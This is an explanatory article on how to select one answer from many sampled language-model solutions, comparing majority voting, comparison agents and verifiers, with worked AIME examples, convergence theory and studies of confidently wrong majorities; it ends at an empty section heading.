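# Choosing among several sampled LLM solutions: majority vote, comparison agents and wrong majorities

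## The problem of choosing among sampled solutions

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When it gets the same mathematics or programming problem twice, it often writes two different solutions, which may end in different answers. Researchers and developers use this variation by running a model many times on one problem. Each complete solution, generated without access to the others, is a sample, and the samples for one problem form its candidate pool. A person or program must then choose one solution from the pool.

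There are two main ways to choose. A majority vote returns the most frequent final answer, even if that answer has under half the votes. A comparison agent is another model call that reads two or more candidate solutions and picks between them. A single-solution verifier is a similar model call that scores one candidate without seeing the others.

### Two hundred solutions to one contest problem

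The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Problem 11 of the second 2024 paper asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy

a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 samples on this problem from a September 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The samples ended in 15 different answers. The most common answer was 1, with 124 votes, so a majority vote returns 1. The second most common answer, 7, had 21 votes, and only one sample gave the correct answer, 601. Zhao and colleagues also had the same model check each solution repeatedly for errors and averaged the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. The 601 solution scored 0.98,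 the next-best answer, 6, scored 0.76, and no solution ending in 1 scored above 0.36. Picking the highest-scoring solution therefore gives the correct answer here.

The proof that 601 is right is short, and Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME II Problems/Problem 11* gives several versions of it. Pairing the terms of the second condition turns its left side into ab(a + b) + bc(b + c) + ca(c + a). Because the three numbers sum to 300, a + b equals 300 − c, and the other two brackets work the same way. The left side is then 300(ab + bc + ca) − 3abc. Setting this equal to 6,000,000 and dividing by 3 gives

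100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

Now expand a product that contains the same expression:

(100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 1,000,000 − 10,000(a + b + c) + 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 1,000,000 − 3,000,000 + 2,000,000 = 0.

At least one of the three numbers must therefore be 100. RandomMath's *problem 11* also shows the converse: if c = 100 and a + b = 200, the left side of the second condition is 100(a + b)² + 200c² = 6,000,000, whatever a and b are. If a = 100, b can be any integer from 0 to 200 and determines c, which gives 201 triples. The same is true for b = 100 and for c = 100, which gives 3 × 201 = 603 in total. This counts (100, 100, 100) three times, so we subtract 2 to get 601.

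The popular wrong answer, 1, probably comes from solvers who find the triple (100, 100, 100) and take it for the only solution. It is the obvious triple to try, and it works because each of the six terms is then 1,000,000. The answers 6 and 7 would fit a solver who also found (0, 100, 200), which has six orderings, and stopped there. These explanations are inferred from the problem, and Zhao and colleagues do not report them.

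### Why repeated runs differ, and how software reads off the answers

A model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. An early draw can decide whether the model looks for an algebraic identity or starts trying numbers, and later steps build on that choice.

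Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have about 91% and 9% at T = 0.6, and about 72% and 28% at T = 1.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Zhao and colleagues drew their Gemini samples at T = 1.5, and Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled three smaller open models at T = 0.6.

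The exact sampling temperature may matter less than one would expect. Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 on 100 training problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with 20 samples per problem. At every temperature, the majority answer was correct on 73 to 76 problems, and at least one sample was correct on 89 to 94. They tested one model on fairly easy problems, so the result does not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

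Users of some newer models cannot change the temperature. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes a notice from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any non-default value, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also describes the sampling parameters as removed. Even where users can set the temperature to 0, runs are not always identical. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. They warn that outputs may still vary because the provider's computation may not be deterministic.

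Voting also requires extracting a final answer from each sample and deciding which answers match. For AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues told the model to put its result in a box at the end of the solution. A further model call then extracted the final answer, and two answers matched only if their strings were identical, ignoring spaces at either end. This rule does little harm when answers are whole numbers, but it would treat 7/2 and 3.5 as different answers and split the vote between them. Ma and Zhang put answers into a common format before grouping them. They left out samples that broke off early or gave no usable answer, so a vote over 16 samples can include fewer than 16 answers.

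Even with multiple-choice questions, the software has to find the chosen letter in the response. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) describes a parser that tries a list of text patterns in order, from an explicit "ANSWER: X" down to a stray option letter. If none matches, the program asks the question again up to three times, and an entry that fails every time stays unparsed. Some tasks, such as program repair, have no short final answer. Two correct repairs to the same program seldom match line for line, so counting identical outputs is of little use for choosing among them.

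### Single-sample and oracle accuracy

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the expected share of problems that one sample solves. Oracle accuracy, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate in a pool of k. The oracle is an imaginary selector that finds a correct candidate whenever there is one, so no method that only selects from the pool can exceed oracle accuracy.

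*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) expresses single-sample accuracy and oracle accuracy in terms of q(x), the chance that one sample on problem x is correct. Single-sample accuracy is the average of q(x) over the problems. If the samples are independent, all k samples in a pool are wrong with probability (1 − q(x))^k, so oracle accuracy is the average of 1 − (1 − q(x))^k.

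One of the 200 samples for Problem 11 was correct, which suggests a q of about 1 in 200, though an estimate from a single correct sample is unreliable. At that rate, a fresh pool of 200 would have about a 63% chance of containing a correct solution, and a pool of 16 only about 8%. The verifier's success in the opening case therefore depended partly on luck in the sampling.

Models with the same average single-sample accuracy can gain very different amounts from repeated sampling. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its single-sample accuracy over the two is 50%, and its oracle accuracy stays at 50% however many samples it gets. A model that solves each of the two problems half the time has the same single-sample accuracy, but its oracle accuracy with eight samples is 99.6%. Repeated sampling raises oracle accuracy only on problems that the model solves sometimes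 but not always. Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that, as k grows, oracle accuracy approaches the share of problems on which q is above zero, which may be well below 100%.

They measured the gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks graded by hidden tests. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. Eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0%, and 16 attempts added only 0.2 points. The model may still be able to solve some of the remaining tasks, since a task with a very small q would usually go unsolved in 16 attempts.

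High oracle accuracy on a multiple-choice test may mean very little, because random guessing among four options hits the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Lucky hits are rarer on open-ended problems, but they still count as correct, because graders in this literature usually compare only final answers and ignore faulty reasoning.

A vote's accuracy usually falls between the two measures. In a replay of stored samples on 16,278 questions from five benchmarks, Ji and colleagues found that a single DeepSeek-V4-Flash sample was right 42.53% of the time, compared with 63.82% for a vote over eight. This gap may be larger than in ordinary use. To get varied solutions, the prompts asked the model to consider a different answer option each time, which could have led some single samples to wrong answers.

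### Three kinds of candidate pool

Checked against an answer key, every pool of sampled solutions falls into one of three kinds: the correct answer leads the vote, it is present but has fewer votes than some wrong answer, or it is absent. If the correct answer ties for first place, the tie-breaking rule decides whether it wins. The accuracy of the vote is the share of pools in which the correct answer wins. Oracle accuracy is the share of pools that contain the correct answer, so the difference between the two is the share in which the correct answer was present but lost the vote.

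| The correct answer | Majority vote | Comparison agent | Zhao and colleagues: 15 AIME problems, 200 samples each | Ma and Zhang: 150 contest problems, 16 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads | right | can keep it or lose it | 4 pools | 78.4% |
| is present but outnumbered | wrong | can recover it | 7 pools | 9.3% |
| is absent | wrong | wrong | 4 pools | 12.3% |

The counts and shares are differences between published accuracies. On the second 2024 AIME paper, the majority vote among Gemini 1.5 Pro's samples was right on 4 problems, and at least one sample was correct on 11. The percentages are averages over three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507) on contests from 2025 and 2026. Neither column measures how often a majority vote is wrong in general, because that depends heavily on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

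When the correct answer has the most votes, a comparison agent can only agree with the vote or replace the right answer with a wrong one. Its loss rate is how often it makes this mistake.

The reason to read the solutions is that the correct answer is sometimes outnumbered. Majority vote always fails in such pools because it uses only the counts. A comparison agent can read the reasoning and notice, for example, that 124 solutions to Problem 11 stop at one triple while another solution gives 601. A method's recovery rate is the share of these pools in which it picks the correct answer. The single-solution verifier of Zhao and colleagues, with a comparison step for near-ties, got 8 of the 15 AIME problems right. The correct answer led in only 4 pools, so at least 4 of the 8 successes were recoveries, out of 7 possible. These figures come from a single run on a small set.

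No selection method can help when the correct answer is not among the candidates. A new answer has to come from more samples, another model or running a program. A model call that reads the candidates and then writes its own solution can also produce a correct one, but it is then generating an answer rather than choosing one. In Ma and Zhang's pools, the correct answer was present in only 43% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). On SWE-bench Verified, the critics and comparison agents of Sunkaraneni and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 nano's score to 76.4%. Of the tasks that still failed, 89% had no correct repair among the eight candidates, so a perfect selector would have added only 2.6 points.

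Drawing more samples makes a correct answer more likely to appear in the pool, but not necessarily to win the vote. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) analyzed a public collection of samples from Llama-3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, on MATH. As the number of samples per problem rose from 16 to 1,024, oracle accuracy rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%. The share of pools with no correct answer thus fell from 20% to about 5%, but nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in the share of pools where the correct answer was outnumbered. The extra samples therefore gave a comparison agent more pools in which it could find a correct answer that the vote would miss.

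Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so the person choosing cannot tell whether the most common answer is correct. On Problem 11, 62% of the samples gave the same answer and no other answer exceeded 11%, but the percentages could have been the same if that answer had been correct.

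## How majority vote works and where it converges

A majority vote ignores everything in a solution except its final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for language models and named it self-consistency. They write the rule as

â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a), with i running from 1 to m.

Here m is the number of samples and a_i is the final answer of sample i. The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if sample i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. The arg max is the answer with the most votes.

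### From solutions to votes

Suppose six of seven samples on one problem end in 12, 15, 12.0, 15, 12 and 15, and the seventh breaks off mid-sentence. The software first extracts the final answers. Wang and colleagues prompted the model with worked examples that closed with "The answer is", and for arithmetic problems their parser took the first number after those words. The unfinished sample yields no answer, which leaves six votes. If the software counts 12 and 12.0 as different answers, 15 wins with three votes, against two for 12 and one for 12.0. If it counts them as the same answer, 12 and 15 tie with three votes each.

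When several answers tie for the most votes, a random pick among them can settle the tie. Ties are common in small pools. With two samples, every disagreement is a tie, so a vote with random tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as a single sample. Voting needs at least three samples to do better than one.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (*Best-of-∞*, 2025) left out samples without a usable answer, as Ma and Zhang did, and they note that this helped some of the weaker models. If "no answer" counted as an option, it could win the vote on problems where a model often stops before reaching an answer.

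Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree. They drew 40 samples per question from each of four models and compared the majority answer with a single solution generated at temperature 0. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, UL2-20B scored 0.0% with and without voting. By 2025, GSM8K was too easy for the open models that Komiyama and colleagues ran, none larger than 32 billion parameters, so they left it out.

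### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, analyzed groups that choose between two options by majority, as a jury does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in modern form. It assumes that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the (odd) size of the jury grows, and it approaches 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes converges to p, which is more than half. If p is below one half, a wrong majority becomes nearly certain as the jury grows, for the same reason.

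Real jurors seldom meet the independence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, even if they never speak to each other, because they hear the same witnesses. One convincing liar can mislead them all. The model's training and the wording of the problem likewise affect every sample from a language model. But for a given model, prompt and settings, each sample is a random draw from the same distribution, so the samples are independent as the theorem requires. The shared causes instead affect p, the probability that a sample is correct, which is low for every sample on a misleading problem.

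The theorem therefore applies to one problem at a time, and nothing guarantees that p exceeds one half on that problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma for juries. Jurors' votes are plausibly independent only if we hold all their shared circumstances fixed, and in some of those circumstances most jurors will be wrong.

Most technical problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a version of the theorem for any number of options. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Convergence can be slow. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances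 of choosing two wrong ones, they calculate that the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 61% with 51 and 97% with 1,001.

Their proof requires only that one option be more probable than the others, so it also holds when that option is wrong. For a language model, the vote converges on the modal answer, the one the model would give most often if sampled without limit. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved that as the pools grow, the vote's accuracy on a whole benchmark likewise approaches the share of problems whose modal answer is correct, and the remaining difference shrinks exponentially. This explains why the vote's accuracy stayed near 60% in Li and Li's analysis of Llama-3-70B while oracle accuracy kept rising.

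Komiyama and colleagues estimated this limit for newer models from at least 80 samples per problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, the limit was 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, or 27 of the 30 problems. On the other three, the model's most frequent answer was wrong, so drawing more samples would only make the vote more likely to return that answer.

### How many samples the vote needs

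How fast the vote settles depends mainly on the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers. Call this gap γ, let K be the number of samples, and let A be the number of different answers the model might give. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves the following bound:

P(the vote returns the modal answer) ≥ 1 − (A − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

The bound comes from comparing the modal answer with each rival separately. Each new sample changes the modal answer's lead over a given rival by +1, −1 or 0, and raises it by at least γ on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. It implies that the chance of the lead being zero or negative after K samples is at most exp(−Kγ²/2). Adding this limit over the A − 1 rivals gives the bound.

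The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap γ because the lead and its random variation grow at different rates. After K samples, the expected lead over the runner-up is Kγ, while its random variation is on the order of √K. The expected lead exceeds this variation once K is greater than about 1/γ². A gap of 0.2 therefore requires about 25 samples, a gap of 0.1 about 100, and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000, each multiplied by a factor that depends on how much certainty the user wants.

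A tighter proof cannot remove the square in 1/γ². Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that in some cases the vote still has a substantial chance of failing after 1/γ² samples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, with two possible answers, even a rule that can stop early needs on the order of 1/γ² samples on average to identify the leading answer reliably. They also stress that such guarantees concern the majority answer, which may not be the correct one.

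The bound is a poor estimate of how many samples a vote needs. For two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 116 samples for a vote that is 90% reliable. An exact calculation in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives 40.

The gap is wide on Problem 11, the AIME problem on which 124 of 200 samples answered 1 and 21 answered 7. If those frequencies are close to the model's true probabilities, the gap γ is about 0.5. With 15 different answers, the bound then implies that a majority vote over 50 new samples would return the wrong answer, 1, at least 98% of the time.

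### Three cases with numbers

The table gives the probability that the vote is right for three distributions of answers, with ties broken at random.

| Chance of each answer in one sample | 1 sample | 5 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 correct, 0.40 on the only wrong answer | 60% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.40 correct, 0.05 on each of 12 wrong answers | 40% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
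| 0.40 correct, 0.45 on one wrong answer, 0.15 scattered over answers that hardly ever repeat | 40% | 45% | 29% | 4% | 0% |

With two possible answers, a majority vote over five samples is correct if three, four or five of them are right. If each sample is independently right with probability 0.6, the probabilities of these three outcomes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is correct with probability 0.683.

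When the errors scatter over 12 wrong answers, the vote does very well even though a sample is wrong more often than right. The gap in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one is 0.35, compared with 0.2 in the two-answer problem, so the vote is closer to certainty at 100 samples despite each sample being less likely to be correct.

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and a single wrong answer has 0.45, the vote converges to the wrong answer, but accuracy first rises from 40% to 45%. A vote over five samples removes most of the scattered answers, which leaves a nearly even contest between the two leading ones. The wrong answer's lead of 0.05 takes hundreds of samples to show. (The figures for 100 and 1,000 samples in this row use a normal approximation, because an exact result requires a sum over every possible split of the votes.) *Reasoning Planning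 for Language Models* (2025) proves that the correct answer's chance of winning such a contest falls at least exponentially with the number of samples.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an even closer contest, in which a model has a 45% chance of giving the correct answer and a 46% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. With enough samples, the vote will almost always pick the wrong answer, but by the same approximation, a vote over 1,000 samples would still be right about 37% of the time.

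### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A benchmark mixes problems whose modal answer is correct with problems whose modal answer is wrong. Larger pools eventually help on the former and hurt on the latter, and the two effects can run at different speeds. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked this out for problems with two possible answers. Take a benchmark in which 60% of the problems are easy, with a 0.85 chance that a sample is correct, and 40% are hard, with a 0.40 chance. Their formula gives these accuracies:

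| Samples per problem | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The easy problems have a gap of 0.7, so a few samples are enough for nearly all of the possible gain. The hard problems have a gap of 0.2, so accuracy on them keeps falling long after it has stopped rising on the easy ones. Overall accuracy peaks at five samples, and with 21 it is back to its single-sample level. If the hard problems have the wider gap, the losses come first, and overall accuracy can dip before it rises.

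Chen, Davis and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024, on 500 fact-checking questions with four options each. Accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. On one of the hard questions, the model chose the correct option 34% of the time and a particular wrong option 56%.

Such a decline is possible but far from universal. When Komiyama and colleagues went from 10 to 100 samples with GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose on all four of their mathematics and science benchmarks. Where accuracy does peak, the best pool size depends on the mix of problems and is a poor guide to the best size for any single one. In the table, one sample is better than a vote on each hard problem, and the largest pool is best on each easy problem.

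### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts a careful solution and a careless one equally. A weighted vote replaces the 1 that each sample contributes with a weight w_i:

â = arg max_a Σ_i w_i · 1(a_i = a).

In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the solution's text, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% without them. The adjusted probabilities of different solutions were nearly equal, so the weights changed very little.

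Taubenfeld and colleagues had more success with a direct question. After each solution, they prompted the model to rate it as 0 or 1 and took the probability of the token "1" as the confidence score c_i. They then set

w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T),

where T is a tuning parameter, separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T gives all samples nearly the same weight and restores the plain vote. A very small T gives almost all of the weight to the most confident sample. Across nine open models from 2024 and four benchmarks, a weighted vote over 10 samples was on average as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6. The saving in samples is large, but the gain in accuracy is small: with 10 samples each, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms.

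A confidence score used to weight votes must separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem. A score that is high on every easy problem and low on every hard one may match the model's overall accuracy perfectly, but it gives all samples for a problem the same weight. In the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the score that best matched actual accuracy was the least useful for voting.

Newer evidence for weighted voting is less favorable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared it with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, using eight models and five benchmarks. After a statistical correction, weighted voting did not beat plain voting in any of them. The two chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Althoubi also found that answers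 to which a model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be correct when its reasoning mode was off, but less likely when it was on. A weighting scheme tuned on one model may therefore reduce accuracy on another, or on the same model with different settings.

Confidence scores seem to work better for weighting votes than for picking one solution outright. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares both uses on the same pools of 256 solutions. Weighting each vote by the solution's certainty rank gave 79.63% accuracy, while returning the most certain solution gave 73.85%.

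Weighting the votes can change which answer the vote converges on. A second theorem by Wu and colleagues implies that, in the limit, the winner is the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. A correct answer with a probability of 0.40 can overtake a wrong one with 0.45 if its solutions have an average weight more than 12.5% higher. On Problem 11, the one correct solution would have needed more than 124 times the average weight of the solutions that ended in 1.

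### Programs, proofs and designs

Two correct programs for the same task rarely have the same text, but they should behave alike. *Semantic Voting* (2026) runs every candidate program on the same set of inputs, with a limit of five seconds per run. For each input, it records the output, the type of error or a timeout. It then groups programs with identical records and selects one from the largest group, with preference for groups that ran without errors. The method doesn't need correct outputs, and a language model can write the inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) instead uses fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of varied inputs.

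Exact matching of behavior has a weakness. In a made-up example, five programs are meant to return the average of a list, but the task description doesn't say what they should do with an empty list.

| Program | Result for [1, 2] | Result for [4] | Result for [] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | None |
| C | 1.5 | 4 | error |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Programs A, B and C are all acceptable, but strict matching puts them in separate groups because they treat the empty list differently. D and E both wrongly round down, so they form a group of two and win. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls strict matching brittle for this reason. An alternative is to choose the medoid, the program that disagrees least with the others. Program A differs from each of the other four on one input, for a total of four disagreements. D and E have five each, and B and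 C have six each, so A wins. Looser matching does not help if most of the programs share the same bug.

Majority vote is harder to apply to written proofs. Every attempt to prove a given theorem ends in the same conclusion, so voting on conclusions does not separate sound proofs from flawed ones. An engineering design may have neither a final answer to compare nor a program to run.

For outputs like these, a model can judge which candidate is most typical. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) introduced this approach and applied it to mathematics, open-ended questions, code and summaries of long texts. The method puts all the responses into one prompt and instructs the model to pick the most consistent one. The model reads the candidates, as a comparison agent does, but it is told to find the consensus, not the best solution. If it follows that instruction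 well, it will pick a popular error just as a vote count would.

The model may also follow the instruction badly. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) shows two responses to a prompt of this kind. On a grade-school word problem, the model went through the answers step by step, but on a programming task it named a winner without analysis. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that Universal Self-Consistency loses accuracy on questions with short answers, where ordinary counting works. Oh and Lee's alternative has the model turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the response closest in meaning to the rest. It adds at most 0.9% to the running time, and on average it was more accurate than both exact counting and Universal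 Self-Consistency on benchmarks with short and with long answers.

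## How often the majority is wrong, and why

How often a majority vote is wrong depends on the model and the questions. In Ma and Zhang's tests, it was wrong about 22% of the time, and on harder questions it can be wrong more often than right.

Many wrong majorities are wide, because a model can give the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. Checking for low agreement would therefore miss them.

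### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often the majority is wrong using 265,000 samples from three 2025 OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The 53 participants, all from a graduate computer science course, wrote their own prompts. Each ran the same questions under two conditions, either two models or two prompting styles, and drew 50 samples per question in each condition at temperature 1.0. The question sets overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people tested each question in each condition. This produced 5,300 entries, each made up of one person's 50 samples for one question in one condition.

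Half of the entries are for AIME problems and half are for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Ding counted agreement as high if it was 0.8 or more, meaning that at least 40 of the 50 samples gave the same answer. The table shows the GPQA results.

| Model and prompt | Majority wrong, all entries | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Majority wrong in those entries | Majority wrong in the other entries |
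|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, plain | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain | 48% | 59% | 39% | about 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 77% of its entries, and 48% of those majorities were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Its low-agreement majorities were wrong more often, but about seven in ten of its wrong majorities had high agreement. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1, even though its samples agreed less. When participants prompted it to reason step by step, it reached high agreement just as often, but the share of those majorities that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%.

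The participants did not record which version of each model they used and may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 48 GPQA questions, using known model versions, one prompt and 20 samples per question. Each model's majority answer was right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1 again had the higher average agreement (0.89 against 0.82), so the larger model's extra agreement probably wasn't an artifact of the course data.

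Agreement among samples predicted a correct majority better on AIME than on GPQA. Ding measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if the ordering is perfect. Across models and prompts, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. A likely reason is that wrong samples often coincide by chance when there are only four options, whereas wrong AIME answers can scatter over a thousand integers. *RESTRAIN* (2025) similarly reports that, for a small Qwen model on the mathematics problems used to train it, the leading answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell.

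Ding also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with 10 samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. Among high-agreement majorities, 20% were wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. As with OpenAI's models, the model with the most agreement was not the most accurate. Opus's majority was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet's on 63%. The test is small, and Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, so the percentages are not comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

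### Most errors can have high agreement even when agreement is informative

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. They took 200 questions from each of four sets, three from professional finance exams and one that required calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, shuffling its options or adding an irrelevant sentence, and made three variants for each kind of change. They then scored how consistent each model's answers were across the original and its three variants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

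This consistency score differs from agreement among repeated samples because the wording changes between tries. Only one of the ten kinds, which repeats the same question with different instructions for reasoning, comes close to ordinary resampling. The results still illustrate a point about agreement in general.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
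| below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, because 90% of all answers were. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 only reduced consistent wrong answers from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations, which implies that nearly all of them scored 1.0. A separate count by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova was lower, with the model giving the same wrong answer to all three variants in 77.7% of these cases. In both counts, most consistent errors were repeated answers, which further sampling would seldom change.

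The error rate at high agreement was 48% for GPT-4.1 in Ding's data and 5.8% here. Much of this difference comes from how hard the questions were for the models. GPT-4.1's majority was wrong on about half of its GPQA entries, while the two newer models missed fewer than one in ten financial questions. Difficulty matters on medical questions too. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous first-round answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, answers were unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. An agreement threshold that works on easy questions may therefore be useless on hard ones.

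### How voting can hurt on most questions and still raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Averaged over all questions, however, voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

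Bahuguna formed the hypothesis from 47 of the questions and registered predictions before analyzing the other 151. Voting hurt on 60.3% of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, well above the registered minimum of 33%.

A made-up set of ten questions shows how both results can be true:

| Questions | One sample is right | A large vote is right | Change per question |
|---|---|---|---|
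| 6 on which a wrong option leads | 20% | 0% | −20 points |
| 4 on which the correct option leads | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| all 10 | 36% | 40% | +4 points |

Voting hurts on six of the ten questions, but accuracy on each can fall by only 20 points. A large vote can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a correct answer with more than half of the probability would lead. The gain can be larger, because with four options a correct answer can lead with little more than 25% of the probability, and voting then adds almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, which fit these limits, the largest losses on a single question were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

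On every question where voting hurt, at least one sample was correct but lost the vote. For Qwen, the vote was right on about 37% of the questions and hurt on about 57%, which leaves only about 6% without any correct sample. A selector that could recognize correct solutions could therefore, in principle, have answered far more questions correctly than the vote did. But with only four options, many of these correct samples may be lucky guesses, especially for Llama, whose single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

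### Why agreement and token probabilities gave no useful warning

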